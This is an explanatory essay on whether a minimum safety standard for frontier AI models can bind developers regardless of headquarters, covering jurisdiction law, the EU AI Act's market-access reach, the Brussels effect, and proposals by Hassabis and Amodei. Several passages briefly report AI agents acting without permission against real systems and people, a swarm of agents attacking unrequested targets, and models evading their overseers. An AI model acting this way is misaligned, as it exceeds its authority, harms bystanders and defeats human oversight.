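# Whether a technical safety floor for frontier AI can apply regardless of where developers are headquartered

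## Jurisdiction over AI developers and the content of a safety floor

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train nearly all such models, and people use them almost everywhere. A safety floor is a minimum set of technical safety requirements that every developer of a frontier model must meet. Whether one floor can bind all of these companies equally, wherever they are headquartered, is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one. The legal question is which states may give orders to which companies, and which states can enforce those orders.

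Most countries have no frontier developer of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. Each has to govern models built by foreign companies that it can neither license nor tax. Only 22 percent of the provisions the paper catalogues are in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

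The developer's location matters because the developer sets many of a model's capabilities during training, before any foreign authority has seen the model. Whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children, an example from Schwab and colleagues, depends on its training data and safety tuning, and the images can appear wherever the model is available. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (the government's testing body) and two developers disclosed that AI agents under test had acted without permission against real systems and people. The Institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. An agent with an internet connection can act this way in a country where its developer has no office or customers.

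### What a floor would contain

Proposals differ in detail, but a floor for frontier models would probably include:

- tests for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that a model evades the people responsible for it;
- safeguards against misuse;
- protection of the model's weights, the trained parameters, since whoever copies them has the model;
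- prompt reports of serious incidents to a public authority;
- a power for some authority to stop a release.

Existing law already covers a good part of what a safety floor would contain. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for AI company staff, compares California's SB 53 with the Code of Practice that explains how a developer can comply with the EU AI Act. Under both, developers must assess the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out cyberattacks or escapes control. Both also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. The European deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

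The bigger difference is how much the developer decides. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own promises. Two developers could therefore promise quite different things about weight security and both comply. The Code is closer to a floor in the strict sense, because a company that signs it must at least plan to defend its weights against outsiders who do not work for a state and against insiders, including a model copying itself out. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

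Safeguards against misuse are perhaps the easiest item to specify, because the tools exist. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on models in operation, lists output filters, customer identity checks and query rate limits among the mechanisms that vendors already offer and that a regulator could require.

A power to stop a release is much harder to fit into a cross-border system. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, recommends that risk assessments determine how a developer may deploy a model, from without restriction to not at all. To enforce this, it discusses a supervisory authority that could punish breaches, and licences for deployment and possibly for development. An authority can fine a developer for a late incident report months afterwards, but an order to hold back a model achieves little unless it takes effect before the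 release, which requires some power over the people who have the weights.

### Making a rule, judging a case and enforcing the result

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the following definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), a 2018 summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to a person or thing, usually through a court or an administrative tribunal. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

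A foreign AI developer could face all three. The German parliament could pass an act that covers a model from a Singapore company, and a German court could fine the company under it. German officials could not then seize the servers in the company's Singapore office. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, likewise said that a state needs another state's consent to investigate crimes or arrest suspects on the other's territory. The Commission also noted that a state has no right to enforce a rule it had no right to make, though even a valid rule may be unenforceable abroad.

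Without help from other states, a rule for conduct abroad can therefore remain a dead letter, as Ryngaert writes in the handbook chapter *International jurisdiction law*. He adds that the strict territorial limit on enforcement has come under pressure in cyberspace, so it may not last.

### The grounds for reaching abroad

The usual starting point in the old dispute over how far a state may make rules for people outside its borders is the 1927 Lotus judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the Lotus, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted one of its French officers. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, but the Court agreed with Turkey that the absence of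 a rule against it was enough. The Court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but that it has "a wide measure of discretion", in words Ryngaert quotes, when it applies its law at home to acts abroad.

Taken literally, that would let any state legislate for AI developers anywhere. In practice, Ryngaert writes, states rely on one of a handful of recognised grounds, which go back to a Harvard draft convention of 1935. The Restatement (Fourth) sums up the requirement as a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. The grounds most likely to matter for AI are territory, nationality, effects and protection of the state.

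Territory is the least contested basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, and it can change what companies do elsewhere by making compliance a condition of selling goods or services in its market. The EU did this with data protection. The law is unsettled on how weak the link to the territory may be. American courts have accepted e-mails that passed through a US server and payments that cleared through a bank in New York as sufficient links. Ryngaert finds both problematic, because the people concerned could hardly foresee that American law would apply to them.

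Under the nationality ground, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. A developer's home state, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff, can usually rely on both nationality and territory. Some states extend the nationality ground to foreign companies that their nationals control. The United States does this in its sanctions rules and has continued despite foreign protests.

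The effects ground covers conduct that has a substantial effect inside the state, even if it took place entirely abroad. Much of the law on it comes from competition cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's decision in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017) is useful because its facts seem remote from Europe. Intel, an American chipmaker, had made agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about processors for delivery in China. The European Commission treated these agreements as part of a campaign to shut out Intel's rival AMD, and in 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion for the whole course of conduct. Intel argued that it had sold Lenovo nothing in Europe and that any effect there was negligible.

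In Intel's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the qualified effects test, under which EU competition law may reach conduct outside the EU when it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects were enough to establish foreseeability. To decide whether the effects were immediate and substantial, the court considered Intel's conduct as a whole. The Lenovo agreements were part of a strategy to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD processors off the market everywhere, including Europe, so Intel could not have the Chinese deliveries assessed separately.

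The Commission won on jurisdiction, but the case still took many years. The conduct ended in 2007, and EU courts later annulled part of the Commission's 2009 decision. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of more than €376 million for the restrictions that the annulment did not cover. The EU's General Court upheld the new decision in December 2025. The judges held that the Commission did not have to show its jurisdiction a second time, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court upholds commission's Intel decision*. But they cut the fine by about €140 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Microprocessors market* (2025).

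The effects test hardly matters for an AI developer that sells access to its model in Germany, because those sales already give Germany a territorial link. It matters when a developer sells nothing in Germany but a criminal uses its model against a German hospital. The effect would be substantial and arguably foreseeable. The Intel case doesn't settle whether it would also be "immediate" when a stranger's decision stands between the release and the harm, since Intel's own deals with computer makers did the damage there. Ryngaert raises a related worry that a person who puts something on the internet without aiming it at any country cannot know every criminal law in the world. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is in a similar position, although a company with a legal department probably deserves less sympathy than a private person with a website.

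The remaining ground is protection of the state, which covers conduct abroad that threatens a state's security or basic functions, classically spying and counterfeiting. How well it fits AI depends on the wording. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* quotes the Restatement (Fourth), under which the conduct must be "directed against" the state's security or another fundamental interest. That describes a foreign hacker better than a developer who releases a model carelessly. The International Law Commission wrote more broadly of acts that constitute a threat to fundamental national interests, and releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons comes much closer to that. International law leaves states a lot of room to define their own security, so a government could probably make a respectable case for applying this ground to frontier AI.

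(States also claim jurisdiction because the victim was their national, or because a crime such as piracy or torture concerns every state. Neither ground does much work in economic regulation.)

None of these grounds outranks the others, and several states can have a valid claim over the same company. Lawyers disagree about whether a state with a weaker interest must then defer to one with a stronger interest. The Restatement (Third) of 1987 treated international law as barring a state from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable. The 2018 edition reduced reasonableness to a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice is too thin to support a customary rule, though he would base part of the idea on general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. A developer that faces conflicting orders from two governments therefore cannot rely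 on international law to determine which to follow.

### Headquarters and the other links to a state

Calling a developer "American" or "Chinese" combines several facts that can point to different countries. Lawyers call a fact that links a company to a state's law a connecting factor, and headquarters is only one of them. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970) shows that even an electricity business can have links to several states. Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated and headquartered in Toronto. It had set up subsidiaries, some of them also Canadian, to produce and distribute power in Catalonia. Belgium sued Spain over the company on behalf of shareholders.

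An AI developer has ties to several more places. Its place of incorporation is an entry in a register, while its headquarters is where its managers and engineers work. Its owners may live elsewhere. It trains the model in one or more data centres, may serve it (run it to answer customers' queries) from others, and has customers in other places again. Some of these are much easier to move than others. *Beyond Training* warns that a determined actor can move the serving of a model to another country rather than comply with a rule. Moving several hundred researchers and their families is much harder.

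A data centre can fall under the jurisdiction of two states, the one where it stands and the home state of the company that operates it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects by number but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among those with a reported AI use. Investment is a rough proxy for computing capacity, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for more than a third of the total value. Still, building data centres at home may not free a government from foreign control, because another state may have jurisdiction over the company that runs them.

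Many newer laws apply based on where an AI system is used. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes two California statutes of this kind. SB 1001 covers communications with people in California, and SB 942 covers AI systems that are publicly accessible there and have more than a million monthly users. A company in London or Tokyo has the same duties under them as one in Silicon Valley. The weakness of this approach is that, as *Beyond Training* notes, a domestic regime binds a foreign provider only when the provider sells into the territory or operates there.

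### An invented developer

Suppose a company called Lintang (a fictional example) is incorporated in Singapore and has its headquarters and staff there. Its parent company is in Beijing. Lintang trains a frontier model in a Malaysian data centre, on chips that an American firm designed, and uses the same data centre to serve paying customers in Germany and the US state of Illinois. It also publishes the weights on an American website, where anyone can download them.

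| Who | Connecting factor | Ground for making a rule | What it can act against at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Incorporation and headquarters | Nationality and territory | The company, its staff and its records |
| China | Ownership | Nationality of the parent; control of the subsidiary, which other states may contest | The parent, which can instruct Lintang |
| Malaysia | Place of training and serving | Territory | The data centre and the chips in it |
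| United States | Website that hosts the weights; origin of the chips | Territory and nationality, over the website and the chip designer | The website, and further sales by the designer |
| Germany | Place of sale and use | Territory, and possibly effects | Sales to German customers, and any assets in Germany |
| Illinois | Place of sale and use | The same links as Germany, within the limits of US federal law | Sales to Illinois customers, and any assets in Illinois |
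| Any other state | Download of the weights | Effects or protection, both uncertain | Users on its own territory |

The lawful or arguable claims in the seven rows seem to offer less supervision than their number suggests if somebody discovers the day before release that the model is dangerous. Singapore can order the company to stop. Malaysia can close the data centre, though a copy of the weights may already be elsewhere, and China can put pressure on the parent company. Germany can forbid the sale of access to Germans but can do little else, since it has no means of its own to keep the weights off an American website. The United States could order the website to take them down, but Lintang could then look for a host in another country.

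The American link through the chips is also weaker than it first appears. A seller can attach conditions when it sells the chips, but American officials cannot switch them off once they are in a Malaysian data centre. If an American cloud company operated the data centre, officials could give that company orders as a US national. Their power over Lintang's training run would then depend on who holds the lease, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

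Small changes to the facts would move jurisdictions to different rows, even if the model stayed the same. If Lintang dropped its German and Illinois customers but kept publishing the weights, Germany and Illinois would join everybody else in the bottom row, apart from any action Washington took over the website. If the founders moved the headquarters to Dubai, Singapore would still have a claim through the incorporation but would lose most of the people and records it could act against.

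### Three tests of independence from headquarters

A safety floor's text, scope or enforcement can depend on where a developer is headquartered, so a claim that a rule applies "regardless of where developers are based" needs checking on each of these points.

A rule is neutrally worded if it does not distinguish between developers by country. A rule for "any model on offer in Germany" is neutral, even though a German authority applies it, because its wording applies equally to Lintang and a Californian company. A rule for "any model from a company with a Chinese parent" is not neutral, because it covers developers based on where their parent company is from.

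Equal coverage means that a rule applies to comparable developers wherever they are headquartered. A model law under which each state supervises the developers headquartered on its soil would name no country, but it would cover only developers whose home states adopted it. If Singapore declined, the law would not cover Lintang, which is headquartered there. A rule that applies to sales in a market has a different gap, since it misses a developer with an equally capable model but no customers there.

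Equal enforcement means that an authority can enforce the rule against every developer it covers. A German rule on sales could apply to Lintang and its American rivals in the same neutral terms and still not be equally enforceable. The Commission inspected Intel's premises in Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom in 2005, early in its investigation, but Lintang has only customers in Germany. If Lintang ignores a fine, the German authorities can cut off its sales there, but they need help from Singapore to do anything more.

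## The case for tying the floor to market access

The only step the German authorities could take on their own is to end Lintang's sales in Germany, and on one view a safety floor needs nothing more. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and developers earn the money back from customers in many countries. If a large enough market admits only models that meet the floor, a developer that wants to sell there will meet it, whether it is based in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Singapore.

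A market-access rule sets conditions that a model must meet before anyone may offer it in a given market. A government can adopt one without a treaty or the consent of the developer's home state, even if that state has no safety law. The rule rests on territory, the least contested basis for jurisdiction, and it doesn't put domestic companies at a disadvantage in their own market, because foreign rivals must meet the same conditions to sell there. One market's standards can also influence other countries. Many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, as Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?*, and a strict enough American test for AI models could become a global standard in the same way.

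### What the EU AI Act requires of a foreign developer

The EU AI Act is the most detailed market-access rule for AI models so far. Under *Article 2*, it applies to all providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for the model. A Paris company that offered its model only in Brazil would have no duties under the Act as a model provider. Article 2 also excludes AI systems for purely military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and development before a model reaches the market.

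A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives examples such as uploading the weights to a public repository, building the model into a chatbot or phone app, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and selling access through an API, which lets a customer's software send queries to the model. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

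A developer can also enter the EU market through another firm. If it supplies its model to a firm outside the EU that builds it into a product for Europeans, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out any distribution or use in the EU. In that case, the other firm becomes the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

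Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, and its duties mostly concern transparency and copyright. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The safety floor is in Article 55, which covers models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models of their time. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a set threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Publishing the weights under a free licence can exempt a developer from some of the Act's duties,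 but not if the model has systemic risk.

Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before putting its model on the EU market. This is a person or firm in the EU that answers to the authorities on the developer's behalf. The representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the documentation for ten years and supplies it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact in the EU and may get early warning of a breach. It probably can't collect much money from the representative, because the Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the developer.

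### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The Act states the Article 55 duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice turns them into a procedure. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a loop that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

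Each signatory defines what counts as acceptable, although it has to justify its criteria and show them to the AI Office. Two signatories could therefore set different standards. Following the Code also doesn't conclusively prove compliance. A company that doesn't sign can choose its own methods but has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate, which is more work.

The European Commission's powers grow stronger in stages. *Article 91* allows it to request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under *Article 93*, it may request that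 a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a Commission request risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3 percent limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching the Act's rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, though developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

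The developer makes the first judgment about whether a model is safe enough, and no official has to approve the model before its release, so none of this amounts to a licence.

### How the rule applies to Lintang

Lintang comes under the Act because it sells access to customers in Germany. Its Singapore headquarters, its parent in Beijing and its data centre in Malaysia play no part in the decision. The European Commission, rather than a German authority, would supervise it. If Lintang signed the Code, it would go through roughly these steps:

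1. Before training starts in Malaysia, Lintang estimates how much compute it will use. If the total will pass the threshold for systemic risk, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.
2. Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release, it settles its safety framework, the document that describes how it will assess and reduce risks. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
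3. It appoints a representative in, say, Munich.
4. It completes the full risk assessment and then opens the service to German customers.
5. After release it monitors the model, reports serious incidents and answers the Commission's requests.

The market condition takes effect well before any sale. A Singapore company has to file papers in Brussels about a training run in Malaysia, possibly before the run has begun, because it intends to have customers in Germany.

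Suppose Lintang has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and refuses to withdraw the model when the Commission asks. The maximum fine is €60 million. If Lintang earns €200 million a year in the EU, the fine is 30 percent of its European sales, which is painful but perhaps bearable. If it earns only €20 million there, the fine is three times its European sales. Basing fines on worldwide turnover makes them hard to ignore, but it gives companies with few European customers a good reason to leave. Once they leave, the Commission can no longer threaten to close the market to them.

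To leave the EU market properly, Lintang would have to close its German accounts and exclude the EU from the licence for its published weights. A Swiss firm that then built the model into a product for German customers would become the provider, with Article 55 duties for a model it hadn't trained. The firm could test the model and add filters, but it couldn't change how well Lintang had guarded the weights or reconstruct decisions Lintang had made during training.

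### The precedent in data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 already reached foreign companies through the EU market. Article 3 covers any company that processes personal data in connection with an office or other establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers companies with no establishment there if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there.

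For AI models, the AI Act ties its reach more closely to the EU market than the GDPR does. The GDPR would cover how the Paris company that sells only in Brazil handles its customers' data, but the AI Act would not cover a model sold only there. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's monitoring clause for models, so it cannot reach a developer merely because its model affects Europeans. The closest equivalent is a clause in Article 2 that applies to AI systems, which are finished applications such as a tool that ranks job applicants. If an Indian firm runs such a tool in Mumbai and a Dutch employer uses the rankings, the Act covers the Indian firm. The clause puts no duties on the developer of the underlying model.

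The AI Act may reach further than the GDPR on downloads. According to a GDPR recital, the fact that people in the EU can open a website is not enough to show an offer to them, but signs such as prices in a European currency help to show one. The Commission's AI guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository for direct download on the EU market as an example of placing it on that market. The example does not require similar signs of an offer to people in the EU, though a court could require them.

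### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In the de facto version, a company that must follow EU rules for its European customers finds it simplest to follow them everywhere. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rules into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs. The de facto version matters more for a safety floor because it would protect people in countries that have no AI law.

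In Bradford's account, the effect depends on five conditions. The regulating state needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules have to target something that cannot easily move away, which in practice usually means consumers. And it must be impossible or too expensive for the company to separate its European business from the rest.

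The EU has around 450 million fairly wealthy people, a market that an American developer selling worldwide would find hard to give up. A developer that earns most of its money at home in China, or gives its weights away, would lose less by leaving. The signatures on the Code of Practice roughly match this pattern. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not listed. Neither is Meta, which has an enormous European user base, so market size doesn't fully explain who signs. The Act also binds non-signatories, so a developer that refuses to sign may still comply.

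The Act gives the Commission broad powers, and hiring outside experts should help with its shortage of specialists. But its ability to enforce the rules against several frontier developers at once depends on staff and computing budgets that the Act doesn't guarantee.

The evidence on political will is mixed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, was meant to simplify compliance and, for example, softened the duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI. But it also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. For frontier models, comparing the EU rules with what developers already do is more informative. An American company that complies with California's law and follows its own safety framework may have to change little to meet the EU rules. The rules would add most for developers whose home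 governments require less, but those developers may also have the fewest European customers.

Bradford's condition that the target of a rule cannot move away is the easiest to meet. A bank can move its capital to escape a financial rule, but a German hospital wants its AI service in Germany. Lintang could move its training from Malaysia to Dubai without changing its European duties. Published weights are an exception, because the hospital can run the model without buying anything from the developer.

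### Separate European versions and withheld models

Whether a developer can separate its European business is probably the condition that decides the matter. A car maker that builds every car to one standard saves itself a second production line. A developer can run the same model with different settings for different customers at little extra cost. How much this weakens the Brussels effect depends on the part of the floor:

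| Part of the floor | Could a developer do it for the EU alone? |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Hardly. The results describe the model wherever people use it |
| Protection of the weights | No. A thief who copies them in Texas can use them in France |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes, at some cost, since a second version needs its own tests |
| Output filters, identity checks, rate limits | Yes, cheaply, by the customer's country |
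| Incident reports | Largely. A report to the AI Office need not go to anyone else |
| Holding back a release | Yes. The service can open everywhere except the EU |

So a Brussels effect is plausible for testing and security. If Lintang hardens its data centre to satisfy the AI Office, customers in Illinois also benefit, as does anyone who might be harmed if criminals stole the model. The effect is much less certain for safeguards on use. Lintang could learn from its European tests that the model gives useful help with nerve agents, then filter those answers only for users in the EU. The Act is concerned with systemic risk "at Union level", and a company short of money might not extend filters that annoy paying customers beyond what the law requires, even though this would be a strange choice and would look terrible in court after an attack.

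A developer can also stay out of Europe, or release there months later than elsewhere. Meta did something like this in 2024. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, although people in the EU could still use finished products built on the models. A model behind an API is even easier to withhold from Europe. In June 2026 the US government put two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide overnight, as the news site TechCentral reported.

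Withholding a model from the European market protects Europeans from some harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot. It does little about the main dangers a safety floor is meant to address, because criminals and runaway AI agents can harm Europeans from abroad.

Excluding a model also hurts the market state. The better the model, the more European companies will complain that their competitors have it and they don't. A threat to close the market is therefore most believable against a mediocre model, for which there are substitutes. Developers and their home states also have leverage. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the forum would use access to frontier models, as well as to markets, to secure compliance.

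### Hassabis's American standards body

The United States has a very large market and most of the leading developers, so an American condition of entry could be harder to refuse than a European one. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would exempt the rest. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

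Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the US market. Hassabis writes that the framework could cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". In one respect this goes further than the AI Act, which leaves the first judgment to the developer, because a model that failed the tests could be kept off the market. Industry funding would also help with the capacity problem, since Hassabis wants the testing body to be able to afford first-rate staff and large-scale testing.

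The plan quickly won industry support, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

TechCentral identified China as the plan's clearest gap, because Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* observed that the only incentive on offer is access to the US market. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis suggested that developers would also value the prestige of the "frontier" label. That prestige seems unlikely to matter much to a company in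 Beijing that can publicize its benchmark scores without submitting its models.

The criticism is fair, but it applies more to some companies than to others. A Chinese developer with many paying American customers would have the same reason to submit as a French one. A developer that publishes its weights and makes its money in China would lose little by ignoring the test. Submitting could also be risky, because the body would work with US federal agencies and national laboratories, and a Chinese company would be giving institutions of a rival government an early look at an unreleased product. American companies would presumably hesitate if Beijing asked them for the same. And if Washington excluded Chinese models for other reasons, such as trade policy, it would have no market access left to offer in exchange for safety.

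Other objections concern the voluntary phase. TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has noted that comparable bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who helped write the EU's Code, wants independent audits and a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. Kahn adds that even a mandatory American test would miss a model a government built for its own military, because nobody would be trying to sell it in the United States.

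The South African news site TechCentral noted that no African government would have a say in a body whose decisions could determine which models reach African markets. Neutral wording in the rule would not fix this, because the people who wrote it and ran the tests would still answer to one government.

### Pooling smaller markets

Countries without a frontier developer could try to combine their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed this in an October 2026 commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states would admit only models that met common safety requirements, including independent audits and mandatory tests before deployment. They would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

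The proposal addresses the limited leverage of a single market. A developer might readily give up South Africa, and might even give up the EU, but losing all of these countries together would seriously hurt any company that sells abroad. A common test would also suit developers better than a dozen national ones. Chinese and American companies might both find the pool easier to trust because no frontier power would run it. A company that sells almost nothing outside its home country, however, would still have no reason to take part.

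Keeping the members together would be difficult. Each would be tempted to admit a popular model that had not met the requirements, especially if its neighbours were still refusing it and its own companies could gain a few months' advantage. A developer could encourage this by offering early access to whichever government waived the requirements, and a home state could do the same with chips or trade concessions. The EU can hold its members to a common rule because it has a court and a commission above them. LaForge and Orr admit that agreement will be difficult and see the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva as an occasion to pursue it. Most members would also have to legislate first, since Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to evaluate models in the jurisdictions they examined outside the EU.

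## The case for leaving the floor to the developer's home state

Some proposals leave the safety floor to the developer's home state, because a company that sells almost nothing abroad can ignore foreign market rules but not the government of the country where its engineers work. The home state would write and enforce the requirements, and other countries would rely on its work.

The best argument for this is that the home state can enforce the floor more easily. If Singapore had a frontier AI law and suspected that Lintang was training a dangerous model, its officials could enter the office the same day, question the engineers and copy the training records. They could order the directors to cancel the release and prosecute them if they went ahead. EU officials would need Singapore's consent even to enter the building. The home state can also act earlier, while the model is still in training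 or only the developer's own staff are using it.

Few companies develop frontier AI, and most of them are American or Chinese, so two governments could supervise most of the field without a treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs in its comments on US proposals. It suggests that with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

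Aviation already works a bit like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies Boeing's designs, and foreign regulators mostly build on that work instead of repeating it. An AI developer would likewise deal mainly with one set of inspectors who knew its systems well.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a detailed plan for American law in three essays in 2026. Much of it needs a government with power over the developer's offices and staff, though he doesn't present it as a plan for home-state control.

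In the June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he no longer thinks transparency laws are enough. He supported them in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have forced companies to work on the wrong problems. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved extremely good at finding software vulnerabilities. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants to regulate them the way the FAA regulates aviation.

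Under the June plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

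By September he had become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and examine training as well as finished models.
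2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where such agreements would raise legal problems.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated something similar for the whole industry. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices needs either the company's consent or an order from a government that can enforce it there.

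Relying on developers' consent may not be enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one as its own policy. These are reasons to give evaluators legal powers, and the home state is best placed to grant them.

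Amodei outlined a law of that kind in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using one internally, or released one. Regulators could block any of these steps. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a model could pass only if its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

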